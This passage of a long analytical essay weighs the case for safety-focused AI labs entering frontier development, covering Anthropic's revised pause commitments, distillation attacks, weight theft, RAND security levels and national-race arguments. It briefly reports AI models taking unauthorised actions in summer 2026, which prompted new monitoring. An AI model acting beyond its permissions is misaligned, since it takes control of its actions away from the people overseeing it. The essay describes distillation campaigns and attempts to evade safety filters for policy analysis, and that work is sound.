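None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the argument for entry mainly addresses. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely, because the commitments apply only when Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, which it concedes it will often lack.

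### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. If normal progress multiplied effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

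Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July change excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow down enough to keep overall progress steady. This may be a sensible clarification, but it also made the threshold harder to cross while Anthropic was close to it.

In August Anthropic reported that the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of that report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking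 that the models had not.

Anthropic reported the determination in an amended share prospectus on November 10. It said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus and found that Anthropic warned in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, then added a week later that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

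Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. Still, Anthropic declared its own threshold met on the basis of a forecast, which a company trying to avoid that threshold would be very unlikely to do.

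Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. The policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments, better internal attempts to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, and outside review of the company's progress. The policy in force until February would probably have required a pause after the same determination, unless Anthropic had used its exception.

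The commitments that depend on competitors don't seem to require one either. In a passage quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." That makes it hard for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a safe lead. It would also be hard to show that every close competitor has contained catastrophic risk, because OpenAI's chief scientist thinks no lab has solved alignment well enough.

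Even so, twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

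In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but in November it paused anyway. Its practice had become more cautious, at least in this respect, even though its promises had become weaker. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. The delay is therefore weaker evidence about its next decision than a promise kept despite a major sacrifice would have been.

### Karnofsky's defence

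Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, doesn't regard the change as a reluctant retreat. He argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive when assessing risk, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause that greatly harmed the company and did little for the public. Karnofsky doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments, but he felt pressure to find that the models were still below the thresholds.

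Karnofsky also thinks the higher targets were unattainable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the capability thresholds for those targets within two years, and he saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without stopping development, possibly for years. A less ambitious target had worked well. The old policy pushed many parts of the company to work together to make filters for chemical and biological weapons hard to defeat, and he doubts they would have done so otherwise.

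Karnofsky also argues that a company gains little by pausing alone. There may be a long period when it can't show that its models are safe but also can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a lone pause to look alarmist and help rivals raise money and recruit. He accepts that such a pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

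Critics answer that Anthropic broke a promise. One says employees described the policy as binding more than a dozen times, and another says people chose careers partly because of it. They also argue that a company has not really made a commitment if it can rewrite the terms whenever they become inconvenient. Karnofsky replies that the revision took about a year of hard work, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He has a personal stake, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president.

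Anthropic's written policy always had an exception, so the promise was never strictly unconditional. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the promise was unconditional, and people outside the company could act only on that impression. The critics therefore have a good case about trust, even if Karnofsky is right that the new policy is better.

His point about incentives is also less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic can report risks more honestly now partly because its reports have fewer consequences for it. A threshold is easy to measure fairly when crossing it triggers nothing burdensome, but such a threshold also protects people less.

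Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic still largely grades itself, and that its own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They conclude that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, and that the new reports and roadmap partly make up for the loss.

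### Other developers' promises

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have said that their protections may depend on what their rivals do. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the industry and said that adopting them might depend on whether others did the same. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment.

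Meta built a similar condition into its 2025 definition of critical risk, which covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model may no longer meet that definition once a rival releases an equally dangerous one. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. By May 2024, it had also given up its legal status as a benefit corporation, which must consider the public interest as well as profit.

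OpenAI's mission and structure have changed the most. Its tax filing for 2023 described its goal as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The filing for 2024 omitted the word "safely" and the clause about financial return. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits, though the original nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board.

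In July 2023 OpenAI made one of the few safety promises with a specific number, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that it never received the promised share. OpenAI failed to keep the pledge without ever revising it.

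Several companies also relaxed their rules on military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, although its usage policy had forbidden military use. A military contract does not necessarily make a developer less careful, and some people would count it in the developer's favour, so these cases are better evidence of how long a company keeps its promises than of its A_i.

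### Where practice became stronger

Not all of the drift has been towards weaker commitments. Within days of publishing version 3.0, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost government business as a result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed one of its published goals almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around its biological-weapons filters and comparing the results with those of outsiders in its paid bug-hunting programme. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself.

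After their models' unauthorised actions in the summer of 2026, both leading companies added controls. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity and triggers an automatic pause if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). According to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), by late November Anthropic was moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security.

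These changes took up the companies' staff time, so they are better evidence than a statement of intent. Most of them came after something had gone wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, seems about right in judging that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

### Why promises drift

Companies made many of their safety promises before anyone knew how much they would have to give up to keep them. In 2023, a company gave up almost nothing by promising to pause at a distant threshold. The companies that make the boldest promises will also tend to be those that most underestimate the sacrifice involved, a version of the winner's curse. Even sincere companies can therefore be expected to break some promises.

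Competition makes safety commitments harder to keep. A six-week pause matters far more to a company that is two months ahead of its rivals than to one that is two years ahead. Under competitor clauses, a single release with weak safeguards could also permit several rivals to lower theirs. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is a reasonable view of who should have authority, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others to act.

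Investors may add to the pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised $81 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the first prospectus that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. So the threshold that is supposed to make Anthropic more cautious is close to being its commercial goal. Mowshowitz also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

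However, ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the November delay was announced. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise doesn't show that investors like delays, but it does suggest that a leading company can delay briefly without hurting its share price.

Staff turnover can change a company even if no employee changes their mind. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 early employees would support a costly pause, and 20% of these supporters leave each year, compared with 5% of the others. After three years, supporters would make up only 37% of the early employees who remain. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. Careful recruits could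 replace those who leave, but people who join a large public company probably have different expectations from those who joined a small one with a mission.

Honest learning could produce many of the same revisions as commercial pressure, as Karnofsky says, but the direction of the revisions is one sign of which was at work. Anthropic's changes on pausing all weakened the commitment, which went from the narrow exception to the wide one to no promise at all. Its changes on disclosure mostly strengthened its commitments, adding regular risk reports and, from April 2026, a right for the Trust to request outside review. Anthropic has tended to strengthen the commitments that slow it only a little and weaken the ones that could slow it a lot. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, but so would a belief that it is useless for one developer to pause alone.

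### What drift does to the case for entry

Founders who enter for the sake of safety estimate V_i from the company they intend to build, but V_i depends on what the company is like when it takes the step. In the earlier example, C = −6, A_i = +4, V_j = −10, q = 0.9 and K = 3, so entry was worth +4. If the developer's practices have become typical by the time it takes the step, A_i is 0 and V_i is −6, so entry is worth −6 + 9 − 3 = 0. If the founders thought the two outcomes equally likely, they should have valued entry at +2.

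If the rival may follow anyway, less drift is enough to eliminate the benefit of entry. A 50% chance that the rival later takes a step worth −4 lowers the expected value of entry from +4 to +2, so the benefit disappears if A_i falls from +4 to +2.

Drift across the whole industry, by contrast, can leave the value of entry almost unchanged. If the entrant's A_i falls by 2 and so does its rival's, then V_i = −4 and V_j = −12. Entry is still worth −4 + 10.8 − 3 = +3.8, although the entrant's own step now does twice the harm. A company that compares itself only with its rivals could therefore find the argument for entry just as convincing while its own conduct got steadily worse.

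The developer may also keep going after entry has turned out to be a mistake. Suppose its A_i has fallen to −1, so that V_i = −7 and entry was worth −1 overall. If it has already made its rivals move faster, it can't undo that harm by holding back now, so K drops out of the decision. Taking the step then looks better than leaving it to the rival by 2 (−7 + 9). Each later step can pass this test even though the world would have been better off if the developer had never existed.

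Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop." That promise depends on the judgment of whoever is running the company by then, after years of competition, new investors and staff departures. Someone deciding whether to join or fund a careful developer should therefore ask what it would do under those later pressures, and give more weight to sacrifices it has already made for safety than to its founding documents.

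## How theft and copying pass a capability to less careful actors

A developer that keeps all its promises can still lose control of what it builds. If a less careful company or a criminal group obtains the model, or learns how to make one like it, the developer's filters and access rules don't apply to the copy. A capability can spread in at least five ways, though the case for safety-focused entry assumes that it stays with the careful developer.

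| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs | When it becomes useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The complete model | Computers to run it | Almost at once |
| Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) | Some of the model's abilities, mainly on chosen tasks | Access to the original and a model of its own to train | After a round of training |
| Leaked methods | A way to build better models | Chips, data and engineers | After the next training run, and in later ones too |
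| Staff moves | Methods, and experience of using them | Chips and data | Once the recruit's work reaches a new model |
| Open release | The complete model, for everyone | Computers to run it | Almost at once |

### Stolen weights

The research organisation RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that thieves would want the weights above all because stealing them lets a thief skip training, which accounts for nearly all the expense. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or under $7 per million words.

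RAND knows of one or possibly two irreversible leaks of leading models: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

A breach at Anthropic in April 2026 was less serious. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors got no weights or customer data. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, apparently describing the same breach, dates the first access to the day Anthropic launched its restricted programme. Anthropic could cut off the contractors by cancelling the key, but someone who had stolen the weights could have kept the model permanently.

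### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation is a normal way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes contentious when a company distills a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude this way through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

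| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Distillation can therefore begin within a day of a model's release, although the copier still has to train its own model afterwards.

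None of the three companies had responded publicly or to reporters when TechInformed covered the allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, and that other firms corroborated some of its findings. It described this evidence but did not publish the records. It also competes with all three companies and used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) calls the alleged offence a violation of corporate law, but Anthropic alleges only breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions in its statement.

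The number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability the companies gained. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), attributes DeepSeek's success with limited computing at least partly to its algorithmic innovations, and counts distillation from reasoning models among them. Both could be right, but neither source measures how much of the progress came from Claude.

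Anthropic's experiments are better evidence that distillation works. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company trained base models on Claude transcripts to test two defences. One replaces the model's written reasoning with summaries, and the other shortens the text it produces between actions. The defences clearly reduced what the base models gained in coding and cyber skills, which implies that training on unprotected transcripts does pass on those skills. Results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

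Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This seems right by default, since the company copying the model can leave refusals out of its training data, but it could also add its own safeguards. The weak safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 are consistent with Anthropic's argument, though they don't show that the model's cyber skills came from Claude.

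### Methods and the people who know them

A company can also learn how its rival builds models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a company a year behind learned all of its rival's methods, it could therefore match the rival's performance with about 35% of the computing it would otherwise have needed.

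These methods are harder to guard than weights because some of them can be explained in a short conversation. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people, including employees who say too much at conferences or parties. A company may also reveal a method by selling a product that uses it, as happened with the idea of models that reason before answering. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, in which a hacker obtained private information about the company's technology.

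A stolen method is useless to a criminal with one rented server, unless the criminal can sell it to someone with more resources. For a well-equipped rival, it may be worth more than a stolen model because it also improves each later model. It stays valuable for weeks to years, depending on how soon others discover it or find something better.

Researchers who change jobs can pass on a capability without theft. They bring their new employer knowledge of the methods, including which approaches failed, and the skill to use them. The new employer isn't always less careful than the old one. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so what they learned there may have helped a more careful company to start.

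### Open release

Publishing a model's weights gives others the complete model immediately, without theft. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies after that. Some control remains possible, however. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands to remove them may have some effect.

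A second company can use distillation to copy a closed model's abilities into its own model, then release that model's weights openly. In that case, the original developer's refusal to publish will only have delayed the spread of the capability.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five levels of security by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of required protection |
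|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two independent layers of security and tightly restricted access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Four independent layers, some enforced in hardware |
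| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Eight independent layers, with weights on an isolated network except when serving users |

A company reaches a given level of security only if it guards every route to the model weights. Excellent software security doesn't compensate for an employee who can walk out with a copy.

In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Karnofsky cites that judgment in arguing that Anthropic should not have committed to such ambitious targets. RAND's experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

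Even strong security can leave a substantial risk of theft if attackers keep trying. A system that has a 95% chance of stopping each independent attempt has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

### Where developers stood in 2026

Developers don't publish their RAND security levels, as the speaker notes in *Security*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about level 3.

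Anthropic's description of its own protections is broadly consistent with that, except on insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the protections are meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the strongest state attackers. Level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic may fall somewhat short of it. The company also said that no frontier developer could yet meet the higher standard.

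In its safety framework, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry when AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and also when it can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow this recommendation if other developers don't. It declared its threshold for automated research met in November, so by its own standard the industry is reaching the point where it needs roughly SL4 security. A few months earlier, the company had said that nobody could reliably stop the strongest attackers.

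In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a list of key security improvements by July 2027, but it thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before those improvements are due. It expects its current measures to stop most attackers who try to steal model weights, but it does not guarantee any fixed level of protection against future attackers.

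Developers don't yet have protection at level 5, the highest level, but there are plans for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements for data centres. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the American think tank IFP, calls for a national effort to reach it.

### How much theft risk a good step can bear

A thief who copies the weights leaves the original where it was. The careful developer's users keep their benefits, and the thief's use adds a second effect. If s is the chance of theft and V_k is the value to the world of the model in the thief's hands, the expected value of the step is

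V_i + sV_k

Suppose the step is worth +10 if the model stays with the careful developer, and a stolen copy would add −100 to that. The step's expected value is then +5 if the chance of theft, s, is 5%, zero if it is 10%, and −10 if it is 20%.

Better safeguards on the original do little to change this. If they raised V_i from 10 to 12, the tolerable chance of theft would rise only from 10% to 12%. Better security that cut s from 20% to 10% would add 10 units. A developer that filters requests very well but is mediocre at guarding its weights could therefore do harm by taking the step, even if its filters do well on every test.

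Distillation can have the same effect even if nobody can steal the weights. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a careless rival distils the model, and that the copy does a fifth as much harm as stolen weights would, or 20. The step is then worth 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8. Restricting access would lower that probability, since a rival can only distil a model it can use. This is another argument for a limited release like the one Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview.

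According to the commentary, Anthropic's August report warns that blocking other ways of extracting a model's abilities makes stealing its weights more attractive. A company that improves its defences against distillation may therefore also need better physical and network security.

### What the thief would have built anyway

The figure of −100 overstates the harm from theft if the thief would soon have had a similar model anyway. Suppose the 100 units of harm are spread evenly over 24 months, after which the world's defences have caught up. If the thief would have built its own version after six months, the theft adds only six months of harm, or 25 units. The step then breaks even at s = 40%.

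| Time until the thief would have had a similar model | Extra harm from theft | Break-even chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5 | 80% |
| 6 months | 25 | 40% |
| 12 months | 50 | 20% |
| 24 months or more | 100 | 10% |

This correction makes theft seem much less important for capabilities that rivals will match within months. But it is too large if the stolen model helps the thief build the next one, a concern that matters most for models that can do AI research. If a theft also brought the thief's next model forward by six months, and that added another 25 units of harm, the break-even chance would fall from 40% back to 20%.

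A careful developer also gives thieves another target. Suppose a rival will take the same step anyway and has a 50% chance of having its weights stolen, while the careful developer has a 20% chance. If the two risks are independent, the careful developer's entry raises the chance that a thief gets at least one copy from 50% to 60%. With V_k back at −100, this lowers the expected value by 10 units, which cancels the benefit of a step worth +10. If the careful developer displaced its rival completely, the chance of theft would instead fall from 50% to 20%.

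### Whether a thief could use what it stole

RAND's figures suggest that the need for computers and skilled staff, which makes some people doubt that stolen weights would be worth so much, is a weak obstacle to using a model on a small scale. It is a stronger obstacle to running thousands of copies at once, which automating a large research programme would require. V_k should therefore be much worse for a thief with its own data centres than for a small criminal group, unless the group publishes or sells the weights.

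A single theft of weights also loses much of its value quickly, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A thief with year-old weights might do better to download a free model. However, RAND notes that the most advanced intruders usually remain undiscovered for years, and an intruder who stayed inside a company that long could take each new model as it appeared.

### What heavy security costs

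Strong protection of model weights can interfere with the work that makes a developer careful. RAND expects level 4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels do. Some of its experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others considered that limit unnecessary or unworkable. Such limits would especially hinder safety researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they need unusually deep access.

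Protecting methods is even more disruptive because it means controlling what people know and whom they tell. For the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures that include publication reviews, travel restrictions and, at level 5, on-site living quarters. These measures would also divide knowledge so that few people understood a whole system, which could make it harder to notice a danger that spanned several teams.

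Protecting a model from theft and copying also hinders outside checking. Independent evaluators need access to models and internal records, but every additional person with access is another possible leak. Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but it also hides the original from outside researchers who might want to check it for signs of deception.

Anthropic has begun to measure some of these costs by running work in prototype environments designed for isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, though its prototypes had not focused on physical security to match the network isolation.

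Security and oversight sometimes support each other. The central records Anthropic is building to catch spies should also help it notice its own models misbehaving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protections among their level 2 measures.

How much security is worth its burden depends on how soon the thief would have built the same capability anyway. Suppose stricter security would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 10% but do 4 units of harm by slowing safety research. If theft adds 100 units of harm, the stricter security prevents 10 units of expected harm, more than the 4 it causes. If theft adds only 25, because the thief is six months from building the same thing, it prevents 2.5 units and does more harm than good.

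## Whether the developer's country changes the value of the step

The attackers that developers find hardest to stop work for states, and people who fear that a foreign state will steal a model usually also fear that it will build one first. They tend to conclude that developers in the better country should take the next capability step. That argument often runs together three claims:

1. A developer's country predicts how careful the developer is.
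2. It decides which government can command the system.
3. It decides whose values and interests the system serves.

If only the first claim is true, nationality is just a clue to A_i, and it adds little for someone who has already inspected a developer's safeguards and security. The other two claims matter even when outsiders know a developer's practices perfectly, because its government may override them. Suppose a step is worth +2 if the developer keeps control of the system, but −10 if its government takes the system over to suppress dissent. The step then does good on average only if the chance of a takeover is below about 17%.

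### Nationality as a guide to care

The three companies that fail the AI Safety Index are xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem, but its scores only partly support this. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. In 13 of the 15 pairings of an American company with a Chinese one, the American company scores higher. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the two national averages. Nationality is therefore a fair guide for someone who knows nothing else about a company, but examining the company itself is much more informative.

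Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a finding that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. None had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. This finding again measures what companies publish, and Anthropic competes with these labs. However, government tests of Chinese models' safeguards also raise concerns about safety.

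China has binding rules on generative AI. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The output of any public service must uphold "core socialist values." Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated material. These rules mix safety with censorship, and they don't cover systems that companies keep for their own research. They also do little to restrict people abroad who download a model's weights.

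Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry association. At an earlier summit in Seoul, Z.ai (then called Zhipu), Mistral and 14 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either Z.ai or Mistral.

The institute attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership. Its reviewers criticised both companies for relying on government guidance to address the gravest risks. Mistral, a French company, came last even though the institute considers the European Union a leader in AI safety regulation. National rules can apparently raise the minimum standard a company meets without making it a careful developer.

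Chinese developers also publish their models' weights more often. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from this, but Z.ai released two more open-weight models that summer. Open release makes misuse easier, as earlier cases showed. But it also weakens the second claim, because Beijing has no more control than the developer does over a copy running on someone else's server. Any censorship the developer trained into the model may remain, though users can try to remove it.

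### The case for a democratic lead

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes the most detailed argument about power. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Suppose a crackdown needs 20 officials to cooperate, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. All 20 will comply about 12% of the time. If AI does most of the work and only three people have to cooperate, all three will comply about 73% of the time.

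Amodei worries most about autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most dangerous potential user because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so a country that gets ahead might become impossible to catch. A balance of power between countries wouldn't stop governments from repressing their own people.

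Amodei thinks the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear weapons to deter a country from using AI for conquest, as some people expect them to. He argues that powerful AI might find submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. A country might also use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over another without creating a clear moment to threaten retaliation. He is not certain that any of this is feasible.

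Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in his widely read essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. He also argued that a healthy lead would give the leading country time for safety work that it would lack in a close race.

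According to Anthropic's paper, if a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws on its own.

These arguments rest mainly on the second and third claims, and would apply even to a Chinese developer with careful engineers and excellent safeguards.

The American lead is much larger in chips than in models. In May 2026, Anthropic put the lead in models at "at least several months", which roughly matches the later estimates for open-weight models. For chips, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier models.

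### The case that the race is exaggerated

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, an essay quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the real contest is among companies, most of them American, and that many people who call it a national race stand to gain from doing so.

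An article in Transformer lists evidence about China's intentions. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, aims to spread applications through the economy and never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

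China could have a secret project that its published plans don't mention, though a large one would need chips that China is short of. A more serious objection is that Chinese companies can take a capability step whatever their government intends. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by four months. The probability q that a rival soon takes the same step depends more on what these companies can do than on whether Beijing thinks it is in a race. But if the companies rely partly on distilling American models, faster American progress also speeds them up.

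Talk of a race may also weaken caution in both China and the United States. Transformer describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, just after the US government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In the United States, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern a "deregulation sacrifice."

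Many of those who warn about China have a financial interest in the warning. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Such interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't show that an authoritarian lead would be harmless.

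### When a government commands a developer

The US government has shown how much control it can exert over a developer. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily sort its users by nationality, so it disabled access to both models.

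The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export law, which normally covers transfers of sensitive technology, not the use of a model. The department withdrew the order on June 30. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had evaluated the risk that the models could be diverted to people who shouldn't have them.

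If the bypass that prompted the order was as serious as officials thought, their intervention may have prevented harm that Anthropic would have allowed. A government that can stop a careless developer can therefore raise the value of a step. But it can use the same power for bad reasons, and outsiders can't judge its reasons if it keeps the order secret. The order is also relevant to the third claim, because it treated citizens of other democracies as a security risk, which shows that a lead held by one democracy doesn't automatically belong to all of them.

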